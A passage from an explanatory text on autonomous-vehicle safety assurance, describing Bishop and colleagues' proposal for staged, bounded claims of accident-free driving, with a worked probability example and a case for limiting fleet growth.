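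Bishop and colleagues propose a way to organise this. Instead of claiming that a vehicle's failure rate is low for ever, a company claims that a fleet will probably have no accident over a limited future distance, drives part of it, and then uses the result to justify going further. A simple example assumes that an assessor is 90% sure that an update has no serious fault and knows nothing about the failure rate if it does have one. After n clean miles, the chance of another n clean miles is at least

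[0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)²ⁿ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ]

where x is whichever failure rate makes this chance smallest. The minimum is 97%. For the next 10n miles it is 93%, only slightly above the 90% at which the assessor started.

As the fleet grows, such a claim covers less time. If 100 cars drive for a year without an accident and the company then operates 1,000, the larger fleet will drive the same distance in about five weeks. Bishop and colleagues therefore suggest limiting fleet growth so that the risk in each period stays acceptable.

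Even with such limits, the first stage takes place on public roads, when the evidence about the new version is weakest. Before that stage begins, the company needs good reasons to believe the update is safe, and a clean record with the previous version is only one of them.
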